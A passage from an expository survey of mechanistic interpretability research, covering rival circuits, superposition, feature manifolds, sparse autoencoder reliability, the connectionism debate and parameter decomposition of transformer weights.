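$$\text{task error} + a \times \text{size} + b \times \text{performance without the circuit} + \frac{c}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

The first three terms favour small circuits that do the task and without which the rest of the model fails. The last term is new and penalises reusing connections from the first circuit. $E$ is the set of all connections, $p_e$ is the probability that the switch for connection $e$ is on, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weights of the terms.

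On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits that chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and each circuit scored at least 91%. The circuits differ more in how they connect heads and MLP layers than in which ones they contain.

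The last row of the table makes it hard to regard A and B as independent routes to the answer. The model without A still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, yet it does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with B once A is gone. The search also favoured circuits whose removal causes this failure, because it penalised whatever the model could still do without the circuit.

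Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20. A circuit made of a similarly small number of shared connections still scored over 90% on its own. Within it, they found a circuit of three connections that scored 86.7%. This circuit runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output.

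Removing these three connections from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The three form a chain, and removing one already breaks it, so removing a second should matter little unless the connections also belong to other routes. When Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three. Neither half therefore needed these connections, even though they had seemed essential to the task as a whole.

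### Why rival circuits might be inevitable

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting rival circuits. They assume that each connection $e$ adds a fixed vector $s_e$ to the output, and they link this assumption to superposition. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its connections' vectors. There are so many possible sets of connections that some must have nearly the same sum.

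If 20 connections each add a whole number from 0 to 100 to a single logit, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them but only 1,001 possible totals. Some choices must therefore give exactly the same total, with an average of about 185 choices for each possible total.

The general proof works in the same way. Let a circuit have $s$ of the $E$ available connections, let no contribution be larger than $B$, and let the output consist of $D$ numbers. Dividing the range of each number into steps of size $\delta$ gives at most

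$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

distinguishable outputs. If there are more circuits than this, at least two must agree to within $\delta$ on every number. A small enough $\delta$ can't change the model's answer, provided that the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin. A further counting step shows that, with enough circuits per output, some matching pair has little overlap.

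The proof leaves out the rescaling step and assumes that contributions add up even when most of the network is off. It also shows only that two circuits match *each other*. Both could be equally bad at the task, so we would have to assume separately that they match the full model.

Another problem is that the size of $D$ grows with every test prompt. The proof uses one connection for each head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, so there are fewer than $2^{156}$ possible circuits. Each additional prompt at least doubles the bound on distinguishable outputs. With 156 prompts or more, the bound exceeds the number of circuits and the argument no longer guarantees a match. Matches may still be common, since a connection often does similar things on similar prompts, but this would need to be tested.

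### Every explanation of a very small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every circuit instead of searching for a few. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every subgraph and found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

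They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, and not both", or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". An interpretation counted as valid if it assigned ranges of each neuron's activation to 0 and 1 so that the neurons matched the proposed gates. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

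The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

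The count was systematic, so the results can't be explained by a search method that happened to favour unusual circuits. They are less informative about language models, which have to handle far more varied inputs than a pair of noisy bits. That variety would rule out some of the interpretations, though nobody knows how many.

### All the subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests every subset of a group of 12 neurons in a language model, which is feasible because there are only 4,096 subsets. The study was a response to a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

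In the main experiment, three smaller models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this example "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the model favour the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

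Changing the answer seldom required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

Two such subsets needn't be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added up, and in that case the number of separate subsets depends on how far the logit of the original answer exceeds that of the alternative. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces this gap by 1. If the gap is just under 3, any three neurons can reverse the answer, so the group contains four separate subsets that work. If it is just under 7, a working subset needs seven neurons, so any two must overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the gap was less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger.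 Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction of the difference.

In another experiment, where Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country, the result depended heavily on the method of ablation. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions. But replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions (resampling) had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12. The model depended on this steady signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it contained information about any particular country. A researcher who used only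 zero ablation would have concluded that these neurons help explain why the model answers "Paris".

### Does the intact network use these circuits?

The same doubt applies to the circuits of Chen and colleagues, who set every connection outside the circuit to zero. According to Rushing and Nanda, ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, and zero ablation disturbs the size of the residual stream the most. Méloux and colleagues also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed.

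Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that it matters what the removed connections carry. They repeatedly ran ACDC, an older method that removes connections one at a time, and changed only the order in which it considered the heads in each layer. Of the connections found in at least one run, 29% appeared in every run when removed connections carried activations from another prompt, compared with 4% when they carried zeros.

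Zero ablation can't fully explain the disagreement, however, because Edge Pruning, which also uses activations from other prompts, found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4%. These circuits only had to make the right name more likely than the wrong one. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. Fewer circuits meet this stricter requirement, so some of the disagreement comes from defining the behaviour narrowly.

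Using learned switches to choose which of 32,500 connections to keep is itself a kind of training, and it may produce a circuit that does the task in a way the intact model never does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises this objection to earlier methods that learn which parts to remove. If the removed parts are irrelevant, removing them only partly should give the same result as removing them completely. The paper predicts that circuits from those methods would fail this test, because the search checked only one exact pattern of removal. The prediction concerns methods older than Chen and colleagues'.

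The three-connection circuit shows why the objection is plausible. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model finds the right name by steering the name movers' attention away from the repeated one. The three-connection circuit keeps the connection that supplies the head with content but none of those that determine where it attends, so the sentence can't affect where the head attends. The head appears to be a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. If it spread its attention evenly, it would lower the repeated name's logit more than the other's, and so favour the correct name by a different method. Nobody has shown that the full model relies on this method.

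### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits may belong to the same mechanism even if the intact network uses the connections in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with the copying task described earlier. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both this paper and Chen and colleagues', so the two papers don't come from opposing sides.

Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model had to give the target next. The researchers made four sets of prompts from words of different frequencies and a fifth set in which words followed their natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

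The circuits varied widely even between runs on words of the same frequency. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs. But when the researchers tested a circuit on another run's prompts, its accuracy stayed within 2% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

They also looked for a common core of connections. In the largest model, the connections found in all five sets recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Those found in at least three sets recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Previous-token and induction heads, which carry out the known copying mechanism, were concentrated in the core.

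The contrast between 14% and 99% is relevant to Chen and colleagues' shrinking overlap. A connection that turns up in 90% of searches has only a 12% chance of appearing in 20 searches in a row, so a tiny overlap across 20 circuits doesn't rule out a large set of connections that most of the circuits share. Their circuits probably vary more than in this example, though. The average connection in their collection belonged to only about 2.5 of the 20 circuits, partly because the search penalised reuse.

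In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues transplanted the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used words of the same frequency. The transplants that worked best were near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain the answer, so they show that the answers have the same format but not that the model reached them in the same way.

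The stronger evidence comes from a comparison with the six small networks that copied under one cue and recalled under another. In those networks, circuits for the same cue overlapped by 79% and circuits for different cues by 21%. Connections specific to one cue did not help under the other, whereas in the copying experiment, connections specific to one word frequency also helped on the others. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

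Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why two searches might find different circuits: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs are equally good, or the model has several independent pathways. Their results support the first two and leave the third open. They didn't test methods that learn switches, so they haven't shown that Chen and colleagues' circuits share a mechanism. To show that a model has independent pathways, researchers would have to ablate several of its circuits separately and together.

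### What a circuit can still explain

A circuit that produces a behaviour on its own shows one way the network's parts can produce it, even if another circuit can too. But researchers can't infer from this that the network normally produces it that way, or that the parts they left out have no role. They need evidence from the intact network, such as changing a few components while the rest runs normally and getting the result they predicted. For example, replacing Texas features with California ones made Claude answer "Sacramento". This evidence holds even if other circuits could produce the same answer.

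Two circuits are rival explanations only if they make incompatible claims about the same network. Lists that pick different connections from one copying mechanism are compatible and can be combined, but two accounts of XOR conflict if they assign different gates to the same neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest that even conflicting accounts may be acceptable if both predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. On that view, the choice between them is a matter of convenience, and neither has explanatory priority.

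Redundancy also affects how much an explanation has to include. An explanation of why GPT-2 answered "Mary" on an ordinary run can mostly leave out the backup heads, because they contributed little. But anyone who wants to stop the model from giving that answer has to account for them, because they would take over as soon as the main heads were removed.

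## Overlapping representations and joint dependence

Backup heads and rival circuits make it harder to say which part explains a behaviour, but those parts are separate, so a researcher can ablate one head without ablating another. Features in superposition share neurons and dimensions, so changing one also changes the signal later layers receive from the others. Some properties don't lie along a single direction.

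### Three features in two dimensions

The arithmetic of superposition is easiest to see with three features and two dimensions. Let the features have directions of length 1 at 120° to each other:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the activation is $a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + a_3d_3$. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction and applying a ReLU, which for the first feature gives

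$$\text{ReLU}(a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_3)$$

| True strengths | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference completely. When two are active at strength 1, each is read out as 0.5. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one is read out as 0. When all three are equally active, the activation is the same as when none are.

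How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. Suppose that each is active independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. The squared error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, so on average it is

$$3p^2(1-p) \times 0.5 + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p)$$

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, for an average error of $p$. If each feature is active 5% of the time, superposition has an error of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for ignoring one feature. If each is active half the time, superposition is slightly worse (0.56 compared with 0.5). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that the networks used superposition when features were sparse. Olah and colleagues had reasoned similarly about the car feature in "Zoom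 In", although Cammarata now thinks they misdiagnosed that case.

Sparsity therefore lets overlapping features behave almost like separate parts, but only on inputs where few of them are active. When two are active, ablating one raises the reading of the other from 0.5 to 1. A researcher might conclude that the first feature suppresses the second, although the two only overlap and the network has no mechanism for suppression. Overlap also creates accidental connections between features in different layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these connections a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one prompt. Avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which include only the features active on a given prompt.

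### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. In the main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

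The researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The researchers could also predict the count accurately from a single direction ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a good linear fit doesn't show that a network stores a quantity along a line.

Ten learned features divide up the curve. One is active at about 35–55 characters, the next at about 45–65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Two are usually active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them.

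To detect the end of a line, attention heads compare the count with the line width. A simplified version in two dimensions shows why a curve helps. Put the count $i$ on a circle at angle $\theta i$, and the width $k$ at angle $\theta k$. Their dot product is $\cos(\theta(k-i))$, which is largest when the line is already full. If the head first rotates the counts by $\theta\varepsilon$, the dot product becomes

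$$\cos(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon))$$

and is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If both quantities lay along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. The real heads apply a similar twist in more dimensions. Several heads use different offsets, because one alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

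Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within that subspace with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which appears in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum text diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only moderate effects, and most of the exceptions were also related to code.

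According to Gurnee and colleagues, the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing, but the features impose a "complexity tax". If ten features also represented the line width, each head could have 100 pairwise interactions to describe. The geometric account needs one twist, which also explains why the same head works at every width. The curve therefore has priority for this step because it gives the simpler description. The features still helped the researchers find the curve, since their earlier attempts with only probes and patching had made little progress. For the choice of the next word, the researchers had no geometric account and relied on features.

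It is unclear how common such neat curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in three open models' representations of bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

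### Moving along the curve

If a curve is the right unit, moving along it should change the output more sensibly than moving in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They fitted one curve to the average activations for each answer and another to the model's output probabilities, then compared distances between answers:

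| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the activation curve | Correlation with output distances, in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The activations came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so some agreement is expected. The steering experiment is stronger evidence. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated tokens. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 22% of the radius from the centre, not close to any day. Conversely, when the researchers searched for activations that would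 move the output smoothly through the days, the path they found followed the activation curve.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a curve. In "capture", the same few features reconstruct the whole curve. In "shattering", each feature covers a different stretch of it. In "dilution", many features overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct it. They mostly found dilution in the five types of SAE they trained on Llama 3.1 8B. To represent years, for example, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

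This could explain why separately trained SAEs learn different features, since a curve can be divided in many ways. It could also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, since it may push the activation off the curve. However, the character-counting features covered similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so SAEs don't always divide curves arbitrarily.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

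Researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations. Its features don't explain whatever it fails to reconstruct. Even an accurate reconstruction can use the wrong features, and this is easiest to check on artificial data where the right features are known.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four types of SAE on data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK closely matched only 3), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so an SAE may reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the rare features.

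Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with nested features and obtained nearly perfect reconstructions. None of the SAEs recovered the full set of features. None merged nested features either, although one might have expected this from the work on absorption. The typical true feature had a similarity of only 0.5–0.7 to its closest match, and the SAEs used about ten times as many active entries as they needed.

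A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how perfect reconstruction can hide the true direction. Let the activation always lie along one direction $v$, and let $u$ be perpendicular to it, both of length 1. An SAE might have the two features

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u$$

If both are active at strength $1/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ parts cancel and they add up to exactly $v$. This works for any angle between 0° and 90°, so infinitely many SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly. At 80°, the strengths are about 2.9. Removing both features leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves an error of

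$$\frac{1}{4\cos^2\theta} \approx 8.3$$

because nothing cancels the other's $u$ part. A second SAE could use a different perpendicular direction in place of $u$, and then no feature in one would have a similarity above about 0.03 to any feature in the other.

Neither feature has a meaningful effect of its own here, since each depends on the other to cancel its error. The proof shows that such solutions exist but doesn't show that training produces them. A penalty on total strength would discourage them, because the two features have a combined strength of 5.8, while a single feature along $v$ would need only 1. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and only limit how many features can be active.

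### The older dispute about distributed codes

Cognitive scientists and philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1980s about connectionist models, the neural networks of the time. Most earlier theories had treated thinking as a program that manipulates symbols. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed that in intuitive thinking a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many patterns. In one model of English past tenses, for example, the word "go" was a pattern over many units for fine phonetic details. Smolensky held that a description can generally be complete and precise only if it is given in terms of units rather than concepts. Cammarata also gives single units priority, but on the grounds that most neurons are readable, whereas Smolensky thought that single units don't stand for ordinary concepts.

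Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) replied in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* that thoughts need parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, but a list of active units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" would be the same for both. They concluded that the mind is not connectionist at the cognitive level, although connectionist networks might implement a symbolic system. They also thought that evidence of features smaller than concepts didn't favour either side, because symbolic theories can include them too.

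Smolensky later showed how a distributed code can have parts. A tensor product representation (TPR) combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role in the sentence and adds the results:

$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{subject} + \text{John} \otimes \text{object}$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Swapping the names gives a different sum made from the same vectors. If the role vectors are perpendicular, the network can also recover "Mary" as the name that fills the subject role. The parts are therefore real, even though they are spread over the same units. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) links this to current methods by deriving SAEs from TPRs. In its experiments, ordinary SAEs reconstructed sentence representations well, but their features matched known concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained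 with labels.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether a distributed network could contain beliefs that act separately. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, and Inspector Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and either belief would support his conclusion. We normally assume there is a fact about which of them led him to it.

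Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". The network has only 73 weights and biases, and each helps to store information about many sentences. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence played a role in a given answer. A second network, which had also learned "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist.

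Frances Egan questions this last step in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. She argues that a theory's failure to vindicate beliefs doesn't show that there are none, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs. Other critics suggested that the network might store each sentence separately in a way that nobody had noticed, much as a word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete it without affecting the others. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument but saw no reason to expect one.

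Learned features provide some evidence of such a code in language models. Swapping Texas features for California ones changed Claude's answer about Dallas, so it does make sense to ask whether a Texas representation played a role in the original answer. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that beliefs can't be patterns of activation, because a network has only one pattern at a time and the pattern doesn't last. Superposition weakens the first point, since one pattern can contain many features at once, but it doesn't address the second. The Texas features are active only while the model processes the prompt, so between prompts the fact that Dallas is in Texas must be stored in the weights.

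### When explanation in levels works

An explanation in levels can work even if the parts are not completely independent. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described a weaker condition, near-decomposability, in which interactions within parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, but across the building this takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

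For a neural network, researchers could measure the effect $r_{ij}$ of changing feature $i$ on a later feature $j$, sort the features into groups, and calculate how much of the total effect crosses between groups:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in different groups}} |r_{ij}|}{\sum_{\text{all } i,j} |r_{ij}|}$$

Suppose there are two groups of two features. The effect within each group is 0.8, and each of the four possible effects between groups is 0.05. The leakage (the share of the total effect that is between groups) is $0.2/1.8$, or 11%. If we swap a feature from one group with a feature from the other, the leakage rises to 94%. Comparing the proposed groups with random ones would therefore show whether the grouping reflects something in the network.

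Low leakage between groups isn't enough to justify summarising each group by its overall content, because the details inside a group may still matter to the others. Researchers could test this by changing the activations within a group while keeping its overall content the same, and checking whether later parts of the network respond as before. The counting experiments by Gurnee and colleagues come close to such a test. They inserted activations averaged over many texts with the same character count, which removed most other information, and these activations still controlled the line break.

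The answer also depends on the inputs. In the example with three overlapping features, if each is independently active 5% of the time, there is only about a 10% chance that another is active whenever one is. The features are nearly separable on such data, so a model could meet Simon's condition on ordinary text and still fail it on unusual prompts that activate several features at once.

So far, researchers have measured only parts of this. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which SAE features are active together:

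$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two features tend to occur together or exclude each other, given all the rest. For nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures, the strong values of $J$ were mostly within the three groups, much as Simon's condition requires. The similarity of the features' directions did not reveal these groups. When the researchers applied the method without choosing the features in advance, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they consider it unreliable as a general method, because many features respond to a mixture of things. $J$ also describes which features occur together,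 not whether changing one affects another.

Li and Subramani's tests are causal, although they weren't designed to measure near-decomposability. Circuits for different tasks were barely separate when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but much more separate when the units were neurons. So the same network can come closer to Simon's condition under one choice of parts than under another.

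## Weights as the basic level of explanation

Explanations in terms of neurons, features or circuits of features describe activations, which are the results of a computation. The network performs that computation using its weights and a few fixed nonlinear functions, so some researchers conclude that explanations should start with the weights.

### The case against starting with activations

The essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe the statistical patterns at one layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation.

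Suppose a layer approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. Each neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(ax+b)$ with its own values of $a$ and $b$, and the output weights combine the ten results into one number. The rest of the network receives only that number, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters. The other nine are by-products of the calculation. An SAE trained on the ten activations would probably miss the important direction, although the output weights specify it exactly. Important directions would be much harder to find in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups of ten. The by-products might look meaningful, because they respond to roughly the same inputs as the functions.

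Activations can also contain patterns that come from the data. If every input $(x, y)$ lies on a complicated curve, the activations will probably lie on a curve too, even if the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. A reader pointed out that transcoders have the same problem. If a layer only rotates the points, a transcoder could describe the layer as turning features of one curve into features of another.

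Other readers objected that researchers can steer or remove a feature to check whether the model uses it. The reply was that anyone who needs information about the computation to choose the right features has already conceded that studying each layer's activations in isolation is not enough. This is a good argument against that approach but a weaker one for starting with weights, because the essay also suggests using gradients or activations from several layers. It considers weights because they contain the model's entire functional structure.

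### Splitting the weights into pieces

A network's weights don't come in obvious parts, so researchers need a way to divide them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first such method to split all the attention and MLP weights of a language model. Its earliest predecessor, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into pieces that each took up as much memory as the whole network. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used much smaller pieces and tested them by removing random combinations, but researchers applied it mainly to toy models.

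VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. Given an activation $x$, it outputs $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$, so it reads along one direction and writes along another. There can be more terms than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows them to overlap as features in superposition do. The leftover $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training pushes it towards zero.

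A second network uses the original model's activations at every layer to predict how much the model needs each piece at each position in the text. This importance, $g_c$, ranges from 0 to 1. The dimensions in the paper imply that the second network has about 540 million parameters, nearly twenty times the number of weights it helps to split.

During training, the researchers multiply each piece by a mask

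$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \leq r_c \leq 1$$

and require the model's output to stay the same. If a piece has an importance of 1, its mask is always 1. If its importance is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the piece may be absent, complete or anything in between. The values of $r_c$ are partly random and partly adversarial, meaning that an optimiser searches for the values that do the most damage.

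So far, the method could simply declare every piece important. Two penalties prevent this. Apart from an overall scale, they add up to

$$\sum_c \left[s_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)\right], \qquad s_c = \sum_t g_{c,t}^{\,p}$$

where $t$ runs over positions in the text, and training gradually lowers the exponent $p$ from 2 to 0.4. The first term favours using few pieces at each position. The second discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. If one piece is fully important at eight positions, the second term is 12.7. If two pieces share those positions equally, it is only 9.3, while the first term is 8 in both cases. The researchers had noticed that some pieces did one job when $v_c \cdot x$ was positive and another when it was negative, much like the "poles" that Cammarata examines in neurons.

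### Why any combination must be removable

Bushnaq and colleagues show that it isn't enough to remove all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. For every training input, one could invent a piece that gives the right output on that input, and label it as needed only there. One could then add a piece that is never needed, equal to the original weights minus all the invented pieces. The pieces would sum to the original weights, and each input would need only one of them. But this would be just a lookup table, which anyone could build without examining how the network works.

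A model with a single weight, computing $y = 2x$ and trained on three inputs, shows what goes wrong with a lookup table. The lookup table splits the weight into three pieces of 2, one for each input, and a leftover of −4, which add up to 2. On the first input, the first piece alone gives the right answer. But if we also keep the second piece, which should be irrelevant to that input, the weight becomes 4 and the answer doubles. The correct decomposition has one piece of 2, which every input needs.

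The same rule applies to pieces that cancel each other out. If one raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3. VPD therefore has to count both as important.

This strictness lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose input $x_1$ needs the pieces in $S_1$, and input $x_2$ needs those in $S_2$. Writing $f(x \mid S)$ for the output when only the pieces in $S$ are present, we get

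$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

because the pieces that only one input needs do no harm on the other. Researchers could start with single inputs, combine the results into an account of bracket closing or pronouns, and eventually explain the whole network. In the lookup table, by contrast, combining the explanations of two inputs gives the wrong answer on both.

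However, requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible removal would rule out reasonable ones. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add or subtract 0.01 because of interference. If half are positive and half negative, they cancel, but an adversary could remove all the negative ones and leave a total of 0.5. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on each text. They don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations to combine reliably.

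### What the pieces look like

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, leaving 28 million parameters in 24 matrices. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end of training. On average, 205 of the live pieces, or about 2%, had some importance at any one position.

To measure how coherent the pieces are, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one "intruder" on which it wasn't. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, the language model found the intruder about as often as it did for transcoder features. VPD also reproduced the original model's output with fewer active parts than transcoders trained the usual way. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained to match the original model's final output, as VPD does. But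 those transcoders did far worse when inserted into it differently, while VPD's results stayed about the same.

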